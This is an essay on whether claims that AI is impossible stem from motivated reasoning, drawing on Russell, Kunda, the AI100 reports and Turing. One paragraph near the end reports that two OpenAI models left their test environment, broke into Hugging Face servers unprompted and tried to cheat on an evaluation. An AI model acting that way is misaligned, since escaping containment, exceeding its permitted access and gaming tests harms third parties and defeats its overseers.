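# Whether claims that artificial intelligence is impossible reflect motivated reasoning

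## What does it mean to say that AI is impossible, and when is such a claim motivated?

Some researchers and philosophers hold that no machine will ever match or exceed human intelligence. Critics suspect that wishes or loyalties motivate at least some of these claims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, blamed "tribalism" when a panel of AI researchers called superhuman robots probably impossible. The doubters answer that they have arguments, and a few have published what they regard as proofs.

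Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people use their minds for. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would perform about as well as people across the full range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed people across that range. An impossibility claim is a claim that machines cannot reach these levels in principle, in practice or by a given method.

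The dispute is about as old as the computer. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. He also answered nine objections to thinking machines, several of which people still raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses each of them in turn.

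People who affirm or deny that AI is possible do not agree on what the claim means. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) lists rival definitions. Some writers require human-level performance on many tasks, one defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and the paper's own standard is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats general intelligence as always relative to a distribution of tasks and a resource budget, so a claim that omits them is "undefined" and cannot even be false. The paper criticizes people who announce AGI, but the same objection applies to denials such as "Machines will never be generally intelligent", which specifies neither the tasks nor the resources.

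### Six claims under one name

"AI is impossible" can mean that no machine could be intelligent; that no digital computer could be; that such a machine is possible but humans cannot build one; that current methods will not produce one; that none will be built soon; or that machines may act intelligently but will not understand anything. Different evidence would refute each claim.

The broadest claim is that no machine could be intelligent. In the "theological objection" that Turing considered, the reason is that thinking belongs to a non-material soul, which only God can join to a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the conclusion does not follow even for a believer, since a God who unites souls with human bodies could presumably unite them with computers. If the claim is about performance, one machine that performs as well as people would refute it, but repeated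 failures to build one can't prove it. If "intelligent" means "having a soul", performance isn't evidence either way, and the argument is about dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate substances.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued only that digital computers cannot equal human minds. They relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which a strong enough formal system can express true statements that it cannot prove, and claimed that human minds do not have this limit. A digital computer with human-level performance would refute them, but a thinking machine built on some other principle would refute only the broadest claim, that AI of any kind is impossible. Turing's short reply to this kind of argument was that human minds may have the same limit. If he is right, the argument loses a premise, though this alone does not show that a computer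 can think.

Others accept that human-level AI is possible but deny that people can build it. The clearest example comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human-level AI is "possible in principle but provably infeasible". They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a program for it exists. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and any learning method, present or future. They offer a proof that this engineer's task is intractable: as situations grow more complex, the time and data required become astronomical, even if the program only has to match human behaviour slightly better than chance.

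Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, belong in the same group, although their wording suggests the broadest claim. They write that "no machine will ever achieve" AGI and call this claim "modal and universal". But they are materialists, and they do not hold that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Their claim rests on a premise about what people can find out. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a system as complex as a person in a changing environment, and that a computer cannot run a model that nobody has.

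A working machine would refute both pairs of conclusions. A fault in the proof would only remove the support for van Rooij and colleagues' conclusions, and *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes that proof. Apparent successes are harder to use as evidence against van Rooij and colleagues, who hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. A critic therefore has little to offer unless both sides agree on the test beforehand. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim that is easier to test. They expect machines to fail evaluations when developers keep the test data out of training and continually renew it, so lasting success on such evaluations would count against them.

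The claim about present methods is more modest. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach AGI because they turn every problem into one of learning language patterns, and so lack the autonomy that general intelligence needs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related claim that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, since an advance at one level of description is not in itself progress at the others. A system that reached human level by the methods named in the first paper would refute its claim, provided someone had specified in advance what counts as those methods. Without that definition, both sides can avoid refutation as engineers add to their methods, because a doubter can call every addition a new method and a believer can call every later system a continuation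 of the old ones.

To illustrate the claim that superhuman AI will not come soon, Russell quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about it to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng's remark gives no date, so the passage of time can't refute it. Turing made a dated forecast in the opposite direction. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The programs of the late 1990s came nowhere near this, which showed that Turing was wrong about the date.

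Finally, a machine might do everything that people do without understanding any of it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined "Blockhead", an entity that uses words just as people do but has no mind. If Blockhead is logically possible, good conversation cannot guarantee intelligence. Concluding that no machine will ever understand requires a further premise about what understanding is. Only an argument about that premise could refute the conclusion, because the conclusion is not about performance. It is also compatible with machines that outperform people at every task, so someone who worries about losing work or control to machines gains nothing by accepting it.

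Skeptical claims about AI differ greatly in strength. The claim that no machine could be intelligent implies that none will be soon, but the reverse does not hold. A critic who reports that someone thinks AI is impossible, when she said only that certain methods won't achieve it, has misreported her. Skeptics make the same mistake when they use evidence that AI is not yet possible to argue that it never will be.

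### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the experiments and proposed how it works in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. That includes the wish to be right, so she distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion.

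A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be. Experimenters create this goal by making mistakes matter more, for instance by telling subjects that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Such subjects think harder, use more complex rules and rely less on first impressions. But an accuracy goal does not always improve reasoning, so someone can strongly want the truth about AI and still reason badly about it. In one experiment, subjects who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant information than other subjects were, apparently because they were thinking harder.

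A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that this wish biases the search through memory, so that facts and rules favouring the conclusion come to mind more readily, and the person may combine them into new beliefs. But people try to construct a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and they draw the conclusion only if they can find the support. They feel objective because they do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led introverts and extraverts to believe that one trait or the other was an advantage. Both groups shifted their view of themselves towards the favoured trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

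A motivated doubter will normally have arguments, possibly good ones, so offering an argument does not rule out a motive. Vague terms make motivated reasoning easier. People tend to rate themselves above average on traits they can define to suit themselves, and the tendency shrinks when an experimenter imposes a specific definition. "Intelligence" and "AGI" can be defined at least as flexibly as any of those traits, which helps the enthusiast as much as the doubter.

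Kunda thought the case that directional goals affect reasoning was strong, but she called the case for biased memory search "by no means ironclad" because most of the support for it was indirect.

### Denial and its neighbours

Denial is one of several explanations that get confused with motivated reasoning. It is the refusal to accept a threatening proposition despite adequate evidence, so anyone who accuses a doubter of denial has already assumed that the evidence is adequate. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) writes about the dangers of AI more than its possibility. He is hostile to the doubters and compares some of them to people who deny climate change. Yet even he reserves "denial" for those who dismiss the risks of existing systems. For future superintelligent systems he accepts the word "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not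 exist.

Avoidance of consequences means rejecting a factual claim because of what would follow, or what one would have to do, if it were true. Turing gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the objection that if machines could think, people would lose their claim to superiority, and machines might supplant or dominate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as an expression of fears and finds no argument in it against thinking machines, though it may be a reason not to build them.

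Identity protection means holding a belief because it defends one's own standing or that of one's group. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Baum, who suggests that people may find it hard to feel capable if computers are about to supersede them, and may therefore reject information about superintelligence even when it is true.

People also make strategic statements, which are meant to influence an audience whether or not the speaker believes them. Yampolskiy's discussion of conflicts of interest does not separate these from motivated belief, though his examples include both. He cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Sinclair is describing a man who has deceived himself because of money. The oil companies that Yampolskiy says dismissed the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing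 better" also had a financial motive, but their denial was strategic.

People can doubt that AI is possible without having a motive to doubt it. They may not have read the relevant work, or they may have read all of it and made a mistake in their reasoning. If the critics of the intractability proof are right, van Rooij and colleagues made an error in a difficult piece of mathematics, which can be explained without assuming a motive.

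### Causes and reasons

The cause of a belief is whatever brought a person to hold it or keeps them holding it, while the reason for it is whatever supports its truth. Suppose a translator dreads losing her work to machines, so she looks for grounds to think that it cannot happen. She finds the argument from Gödel's theorem, follows it and is convinced. Her fear is a cause of her belief, and the argument is her reason for it. Dismissing the argument because of her fear would be committing the genetic fallacy. Kunda allows for such cases when she suggests that motivation may supply only the initial trigger, after which people think as they ordinarily would.

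A person's reason for a belief can also be a cause of it. If a translator who believes AI is impossible would drop that belief on learning that her argument fails, then the argument sustains the belief, whatever led her to look for it. If she would just find another argument, the first one had little effect on what she believed. The same test applies to an investor who needs AGI to arrive on schedule.

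### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead one to expect different things, at least in clear cases.

| Source of the claim | Timing | Arguments offered | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that aims at accuracy | After a new result or argument | Specific, with a stated test | Confidence rises or falls with the evidence |
| Plain error | After the faulty step | Specific and open to checking | Correction once someone shows the fault |
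| Ignorance | On first entering the debate | Objections that the literature has already answered | Quick change after reading |
| Avoidance of consequences | When job losses, danger or regulation become pressing | Respectable but replaceable | Harsh scrutiny of unwelcome results, easing if the consequence goes away |
| Identity protection | When critics attack the group, or a machine masters a prized skill | Those current in the group | Change when respected members change, or when self-worth has other support |
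| Strategic statement | Before an audience with money or power | Fitted to the audience, different in private | Public words stay fixed while private plans move |
| Denial | As the evidence mounts | Weaker over time | Refusal of evidence that satisfies neutral judges |

Most of these predictions follow from the definitions, but two have some independent support. Kunda suggests that a motivated person may ask hostile questions (is the method faulty, is the researcher incompetent, are the results weak?) until one gives them a reason to reject the finding. A series of new objections to the same finding therefore fits a motive better than a single objection does. She also cites experiments in which people stopped adjusting their attitudes to justify their own conduct once they had another way to boost their self-image. Baum expects something similar of people who feel threatened by superintelligence.

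Harsh scrutiny alone is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. In a study by Kunda and a colleague, subjects criticized the implausible finding that caffeine is good for one's health about as thoroughly as others criticized a threatening finding. Someone who finds machine intelligence absurd may therefore attack a benchmark (a standard test of AI performance) just as hard as someone who dreads machine intelligence.

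A better check comes from another experiment in her review. Telling subjects to be objective did nothing to stop them from judging unwelcome studies more severely, but asking them how they would have judged the same study with the opposite results removed the bias. One can similarly ask a doubter who rejects a benchmark on which machines do well whether it would have been good enough had the machines failed. Landgrebe and Smith do fairly well on this test, since they attack the benchmarks but grant that the faults are no evidence for their own thesis. The question can reveal a double standard whether it comes from a wish or a settled expectation. Separating the two requires changing what the doubter stands to lose while keeping the evidence the same, which is possible in a laboratory but rarely possible with a public statement.

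## Did AI researchers reverse themselves in 2016?

The modern charge of motivated doubt goes back to one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report published in September 2016 by a panel working for Stanford University. Contrasting real AI with the AI of films, the panel wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell read this as a sudden reversal by AI researchers and suspected a motive. But showing a reversal requires an earlier statement by the same people or the same body, and Russell cites none by anyone on the panel. His complaint that the panel gave no argument is stronger, and some passages he does not quote lend some support to his suspicion.

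### Who wrote the sentence, and where it stands

The report was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. The field's main scientific society had run a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, and the project grew out of it. According to AI100, the panel's questions proved too large for one study, so the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed a hundred-year programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. A Standing Committee frames the questions, and every five years it recruits a Study Panel to assess the state of the field.

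Seventeen people wrote the 2016 report. Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel. Its members included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Some members came from other fields, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo.

The sentence about robots is in the first paragraph of AI100's *Overview*, a summary of the report. The *Overview* first calls the frightening machines of films and novels fictional and says that AI is already changing daily life, "almost entirely" for the better. The sentence about robots comes next. After it, the *Overview* acknowledges that people could abuse AI, but says it has greater potential to make driving safer, help children learn and lengthen lives. The paragraph ends with the remark that even Hollywood uses AI to put its dystopias on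 the screen.

The panel confined itself to a typical North American city over the next fifteen years and to eight areas of life, including transport, healthcare and entertainment. It had not set out to study superhuman machines. Within those limits, it was optimistic about the technology. It expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon and discussed how cities would change "as cars become better drivers than people". So it did expect machines to outperform people at some demanding tasks, but it did not explain in the Overview how much more capable a robot would have to be to count as superhuman.

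The panel also made a more careful statement, which GeekWire quoted when the report came out. The panel wrote that nobody had developed machines "with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to do so "in the near future". It expected increasingly useful applications between then and 2030 instead. This statement names a property the machines would need and covers roughly the period the panel studied, so later events can count against it. The sentence about robots has no time limit, and it ends with a claim about what is possible, not only about what is coming. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2100 could accept the careful statement but would have to reject the sentence about robots.

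### Russell's argument

Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. They were now saying so, he wrote, during extremely rapid progress, with "barrier after barrier" falling. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Because the researchers had given no argument or evidence, he looked for another explanation, and he suspected that the main reason was tribalism, an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on AI.

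Tribalism in this sense is a form of identity protection. Avoidance of consequences may also play a role in Russell's account, because in a passage about "various forms of denial" he discusses the impossibility claim as one of several ways to dismiss the risks of superintelligence. People would not need to work out how to control a superintelligence if nobody could build one.

Russell answered another doubter, Kevin Kelly, on the merits. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees, he added, survive only because people let them. With AI100, Russell turned to motives after finding no argument to answer. He suspected the panel of tribalism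 but did not infer from this that it was wrong, so he avoided the genetic fallacy.

He was less careful when he asked what could have "motivated such a volte-face". The question takes for granted that somebody had changed sides.

### Was it a reversal?

Russell's paraphrase is stronger than the panel's text. It replaces "superhuman robots" with "human-level or superhuman AI" and omits "probably". Someone who thinks that machines may one day equal people without surpassing them could accept the panel's sentence but not Russell's. The panel also wrote of a "race" of robots, which suggests a population of machines with bodies, like those in films. A single program that outperformed everyone at mathematics and military planning would not obviously be a counterexample to the panel's claim. Russell was entitled to ask what the panel thought about such a program, but the sentence does not settle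 it.

Russell's claim that nobody had said this before is also doubtful when the wording is this broad. Terry Winograd, who wrote a famous early language program, had become a doubter decades earlier. Russell does qualify the claim with "to my knowledge" and "serious AI researchers", though "serious" could be used to exclude any counterexample.

Russell's article does cite earlier insiders who took superhuman machines seriously. He quotes Turing's remark that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and he lists Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who raised concerns. Their statements show that the idea had a long and respectable history in the field, but none of them was on Stone's panel (Turing died in 1954), so their statements are not evidence that the panel reversed itself.

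Russell does quote two panel members, Etzioni and Brooks. Etzioni had accused the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk of fearing new technology the way weavers did when they threw their shoes into the looms. He had also complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Both remarks are about whether people should be afraid, and neither commits Etzioni to a view on whether superhuman AI is possible.

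Brooks called it impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had given it, yet not understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell replied that the machine might understand this and still carry on, because its goals would give it no reason to care. Brooks's remark does not rule out a superhuman machine that understands what it does to people. If he had such machines in mind when he put his name to the sentence about robots, he may have been rejecting the blind or hostile machine of the films and not superhuman intelligence itself. Russell gives no dates for these quotations, so they are poor evidence of what either man believed before 2016.

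The comparison with cancer biologists does not describe a change of mind either, because biologists who had "always known" that there would be no cure would have held one opinion throughout and hidden it. The comparison also assumes that the panel's members had been working towards human-level AI, as the biologists had presumably been working towards a cure. Russell opens his article by calling human-level or superhuman intelligence the field's long-term goal, but the panel described a field in which researchers spend years building specialized systems for particular jobs. A researcher who has spent her career on machine translation or robot vacuum cleaners can doubt that superhuman AI is possible without going back on anything she promised.

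The 2016 report was AI100's first, so AI100 as a body had no earlier assessment to contradict. It grew out of a 2008–2009 panel that had found questions about the long-term future too big to settle. The sentence in the overview can fairly be criticized for disposing of one of those questions so quickly, but it did not reverse an earlier position.

### Rapid progress and the missing argument

The panel agreed with Russell that progress was fast, citing the "astonishing speed" with which people had adopted AI in transport and an "immense forward leap" in collecting health data. But it judged that nothing yet amounted to "general purpose" AI, and that each application needed years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". On that view, a machine that beats people at one more task is only a small step toward one that beats them at everything, because somebody will have to build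 the next system almost from scratch. Rapid progress of this kind would give doubters little reason to change their minds.

This judgment also partly supports the first half of the sentence, since superhuman robots would not be on the horizon if engineers had to construct every ability separately. Russell therefore goes slightly too far when he writes that the report offers "no arguments or evidence whatever". But the Overview supports his criticism of the words "or probably even possible". An account of how engineers built AI systems in 2016 is evidence about 2016 and perhaps the following decade, but it cannot show what engineers will never be able to do. The authors also admitted that artificial intelligence was hard to define precisely, which should have made them more cautious about declaring an extreme form of it impossible.

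Russell also asks what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". This is a strong reply to anyone who holds that no machine could surpass people, because the brain is itself an arrangement of atoms and there is no obvious reason to think it the best one. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people cannot build such a machine. The intractability proof by van Rooij and colleagues would support that claim if it were correct, but the panel offered no comparable argument in the Overview.

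Part of Russell's third step still holds, since the panel made a sweeping claim and did not defend it. How much an unargued statement by experts should count is a separate question. The missing argument cannot show the panel's motive, because people leave out arguments for many reasons. They may think the point is obvious, have no room for it, or not notice how much they have claimed.

### Other explanations for the sentence

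The sentence may be a careless remark about films. It begins with the movies, follows a sentence about films and novels, and uses a phrase that sounds like a film poster, "race of superhuman robots". The panel's more careful statement about the near future also suggests that its considered view was a forecast. GeekWire took it that way at the time. It told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares "at least for the next 15 years" and reported that the panel saw no cause for immediate concern. Still, an author who only wanted to dismiss the films could have stopped at "on the horizon". Someone added a claim about possibility, and at least some of the panel must have known that it was much stronger.

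The panel may have been responding to the alarm of the previous two years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a detailed case for taking the danger seriously, and Hawking and Musk had also voiced fears. The panel warned that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making AI safe and reliable.

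This passage supports Russell's argument better than anything he quotes from the report. It shows that the authors cared what the public believed about AI and thought the wrong belief would do damage. They also had influential readers. The White House was reviewing a series of workshops on AI and preparing a policy report and a research plan. In the Overview, the panel called for removing "overbearing" policy and regulatory obstacles in healthcare and said funders had underinvested in AI research without commercial uses. Authors in this position have a reason to reassure people, and "probably not even possible" is more reassuring than "not soon".

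Russell found it odd that anyone would defend AI by saying it will never reach its goal. It is less odd if the authors' reputations and funding depended on useful applications, such as safer cars and better hospitals. They would then lose little by ruling out superhuman robots, and they would shed an association that frightens the public. Tribalism is therefore a more coherent explanation than Russell makes it sound.

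But the same passages are consistent with a sincere belief that films had misled the public and that the truth would calm people down. The panel also acknowledged that robots and other AI technologies had begun to displace jobs in some sectors, that predictive policing might lead to unjustified monitoring of innocent people, and that designers had to take care not to build in human bias. Authors who wanted to shield AI from every criticism would have left these problems out, so if the panel was protecting the field, it did so only against the one fear it considered fantastic.

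Some of the authors may have doubted superhuman AI for years but kept quiet until a famous physicist began warning the public about it. In that case, the report's timing is evidence of what prompted them to write, but little evidence of why they held that opinion.

Seventeen people signed the report, and the Overview doesn't indicate who drafted which sentence. One member may have written the words while the other sixteen, busy with transport or education, let them pass. Motives belong to individuals, so accusing the whole panel of tribalism requires more evidence than accusing a single author. Joint drafting would also explain why the same report contains both a careful forecast and a careless claim about possibility.

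These explanations can be true together. In the most plausible version of Russell's suspicion, the panel wanted to calm the public and so examined a calming phrase less strictly than it would have examined a frightening one. That would be motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, and it requires neither a lie nor a change of mind. If members would have demanded an argument for a draft saying that superhuman robots were probably possible, they applied a double standard. Early drafts or members' recollections could help to show whether they would have, but the published text cannot.

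### What AI100 has said since

AI100 published its second report in 2021 and its third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the third report's panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. None of these four was among the 2016 report's seventeen authors.

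Wooldridge said on its release that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality. The 2016 panel had found no general-purpose AI at all. Wooldridge and the panel used the phrase somewhat differently, since a general-purpose tool need not match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, and Wooldridge did not say that human-level AI had arrived. But the panel's best reason for thinking superhuman robots were a remote prospect was that every application had to be built separately, and tools that serve many purposes have badly weakened that reason.

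The third panel also wrote differently about science fiction. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging and that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, fields people had believed were beyond its reach. The third panel complained that the public has had little say in how companies and governments develop and use AI, whereas the first had worried that a fearful public would hold it back.

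Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which covers the report, recounts an incident that bears on the 2016 panel's careful forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. The incident is closer to the film robots than anything the first panel described, and it happened within the period the panel was writing about, which runs to 2030. But an attempt to cheat on one evaluation is hardly a "self-sustaining long-term goal", so the incident casts some doubt on the forecast but doesn't clearly refute it.

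In its twelve conclusions, the third panel neither predicts superhuman AI nor calls it impossible. It thinks scaling, which means building AI with ever more computing power and data, is running short of both. It expects further progress to come from reasoning, smarter algorithms and smaller models. It also warns that, if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The conclusions don't directly show whether the panel would endorse the 2016 sentence, though their tone is very different.

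The change between the two reports is easier to document than the one Russell alleged in 2016, because the same body published both reports. It is also easier to explain without motivated reasoning, because AI systems improved enormously in those ten years and a panel that followed the evidence would have had to write a different report. But the panels had different members, so the contrast does not show that any particular doubter changed her mind.

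Plain error remains a serious alternative to denial as an explanation for low expectations. Wooldridge was due to review the 2021 panel's predictions when he presented the new report at Stanford on 18 November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of his talk, said he would ask why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far scaling would take the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Underestimating a method is a much smaller mistake than declaring its ultimate goal impossible. But if specialists could be that wrong about the next five years of a technology they worked on, the 2016 panel could have been wrong about superhuman robots without any wish to be.

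## What do earlier cases of doubt and reversal show?

Alan Turing accused doubters of machine intelligence of wishful thinking in 1948, seven years before anyone coined the term "artificial intelligence". Doubters later made similar accusations against the people building the machines. Most accusers relied on guesses about human nature and had little evidence of what any particular opponent wanted.

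### Turing's emotional objections

In "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the British government's National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed five reasons people gave for thinking machines could not be intelligent. *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014) explains that he called two of them "purely emotional". One was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and the other was the belief of some religious people that building such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence". Turing wrote that these objections "do not really need to be refuted" and that no reply was likely to prevail, though building the machines would probably have some effect.

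Turing attributed only some of the doubt to emotion. Of the remaining objections, one concerned Gödel's theorem and another held that a machine's intelligence only reflects its maker's. He also wrote that the "very limited character" of machinery up to about 1940 had encouraged people to think machines were fit only for simple, repetitive jobs, in a passage that *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes at its opening.

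The report stayed unpublished in Turing's lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, so readers first met the charge in Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. There he described the "Heads in the Sand" objection: the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so let us hope and believe that they cannot. He conceded that few opponents would say this so openly, but he thought it "affects most of us who think about it at all" and that the same feeling made the theological objection popular. He expected it to be strong in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more highly than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered no refutation because he thought the argument too weak to need one. Consolation would be more appropriate, he wrote, and perhaps people should seek it in the transmigration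 of souls.

Turing named nobody who held the objection for this reason. His remark about intellectuals is a hypothesis about identity protection. It implies that intellectuals should resist the idea of thinking machines more than other people do, but he did not check whether they did. In 1951 he said that the "man in the street" might simply disbelieve reports about computers, so he evidently did not think that only people who prized their intellects had doubts.

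Turing also suspected that people would protect their jobs. In 1947 he said that the mathematicians working with his planned computer might "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever someone suggested handing the work to the machine. Such excuses would be strategic statements. Turing expected this behavior but had not observed it.

Turing may have wanted his conclusion to be true as much as any doubter wanted it to be false. *Irony with a Point* discusses his description of intellectuals who fear for their jobs, and argues that he hoped machines would one day surpass them, turn them into ordinary people and help to distribute power. His friend Robin Gandy later recalled that Turing meant the 1950 paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy.

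Still, Turing was careful about when he blamed emotion. Many people claimed that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, and he remarked that they usually offered no support. He attributed their claims to induction, not fear. A man who has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and each useless outside its narrow purpose, naturally concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing thought this was a poor induction from too small a sample, like that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Russell, by contrast, suspected tribalism when he found that the AI100 panel had offered no support for its sentence about superhuman robots.

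Turing also suggested a way to tell the difference. He thought people who relied on Gödel's theorem would mostly accept his imitation game as a basis for discussion, while those moved by religion or dread "would probably not be interested in any criteria". A doubter who agrees to a test in advance at least risks being shown wrong. Refusing a test is weaker evidence of a motive, because the doubter may think that understanding requires more than performing well on it.

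Later writers used the charge more freely. Proudfoot quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said the philosopher John Searle had a "bias" against the idea that computers could have mental lives, and the economist Robin Hanson, who called Roger Penrose's case a sloppy collection of arguments for "a deeply-held opinion". John Lucas concluded from his critics' rudeness that he "must have touched a raw nerve". Searle, Penrose and Lucas had all published arguments, and Turing had treated the argument from Gödel's theorem as rational and deserving an answer.

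Wapniarski and Łupkowski (2024), in *Rational or emotional?*, extend the charge to the debate about self-driving cars from 2016 to 2018. They call that debate emotional, and therefore impossible to resolve, and point out that people dropped it when ChatGPT appeared. But much of the debate concerned what a car should do when it cannot avoid an accident. People who worry about that must think that cars will drive themselves, so they are hardly refusing to believe in the machines. People may also have changed the subject just because ChatGPT was new.

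### Armer's paper on attitudes

By about 1960, AI researchers had met enough hostility that one of their supporters, Paul Armer, wrote a paper about it. Armer was a senior computing manager at RAND, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up. In "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" he reviewed the arguments and feelings that the question "Can machines think?" provoked. He said openly that he wanted to improve the climate for research. He tried to refute some of the negative arguments, but he asked skeptics only to tolerate research into whether machines could think, not to agree that they could.

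A doubter could grant this modest request without giving up any belief. It also shows Armer's worry that a colleague who thinks it improper to ask whether machines can think may vote against a laboratory's budget, whereas private doubt that they ever will does the laboratory no harm.

Armer was not a neutral observer. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program, with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw, largely with Air Force money and partly on RAND's own computer. Armer's paper is good evidence that people close to this work perceived resistance to it and wanted to reduce that resistance. It is much weaker evidence of why people resisted, because Armer sorted their arguments without testing what motivated them.

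### IBM's retreat

IBM is the standard example of a commercial motive. Nathaniel Rochester, one of its leading engineers, was among the four researchers who proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. After the workshop, IBM welcomed another of the four, John McCarthy, to its research laboratories. According to the National Research Council, the company continued its work on checkers and chess, but an internal report of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI".

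The Council gives no reason for the report's position. The usual explanation comes from two popular histories, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993). According to these books, shareholders asked why IBM was spending research money on frivolous things like games, and the marketing staff found that talk of "electronic brains" frightened customers. IBM then dropped its AI programme, and its salesmen assured customers that computers do only what people tell them.

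Garvey (2018) cites both books as examples of AI history written by insiders and developers. An insider would find the story about timid customers more flattering than the obvious alternative, that IBM's managers looked at the results and did not think them worth the money. Both explanations may be true, since a company can stop paying for research both because it unsettles buyers and because it has produced nothing to sell.

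Later retellings have also added to the story. IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, claims that orders for IBM's 701 computer dried up after the Dartmouth workshop publicized the term "Artificial Intelligence", and that IBM then announced it would suspend further research. It cites no source, and the dates do not fit, because IBM had replaced the 701 with the 704 before the workshop.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a famous checkers program, gave a less dramatic first-hand account in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983), the draft of a talk. He recalled that IBM in the early 1950s "did not take kindly" to an engineer wasting company time on checkers, and he did much of the work in his own time. His program could run for as long as anyone liked, which made it useful for testing new machines, so the test crews let him have the 704s from eleven at night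 until seven in the morning. So some people at IBM thought game-playing programs frivolous well before 1960, but Samuel doesn't mention frightened customers as the reason.

Samuel's statements are the best evidence on whether anyone's belief changed. In 1960 he published a reply in *Science* to Norbert Wiener, who had warned that machines might escape their makers' control. Samuel insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", a statement the salesmen could have used almost word for word. Yet two years later, while still at IBM, he wrote that people would be able to build or program machines to "outperform man in most forms of mental activity", and that the limitation was "not in the machine but in man".

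These statements are compatible. Samuel thought that machines could surpass people at mental work, but only by carrying out what people had put into them. That reassuring limit suited IBM's customers, but he also published his view that machines could surpass people, so he was not hiding his ambitions for the company's sake.

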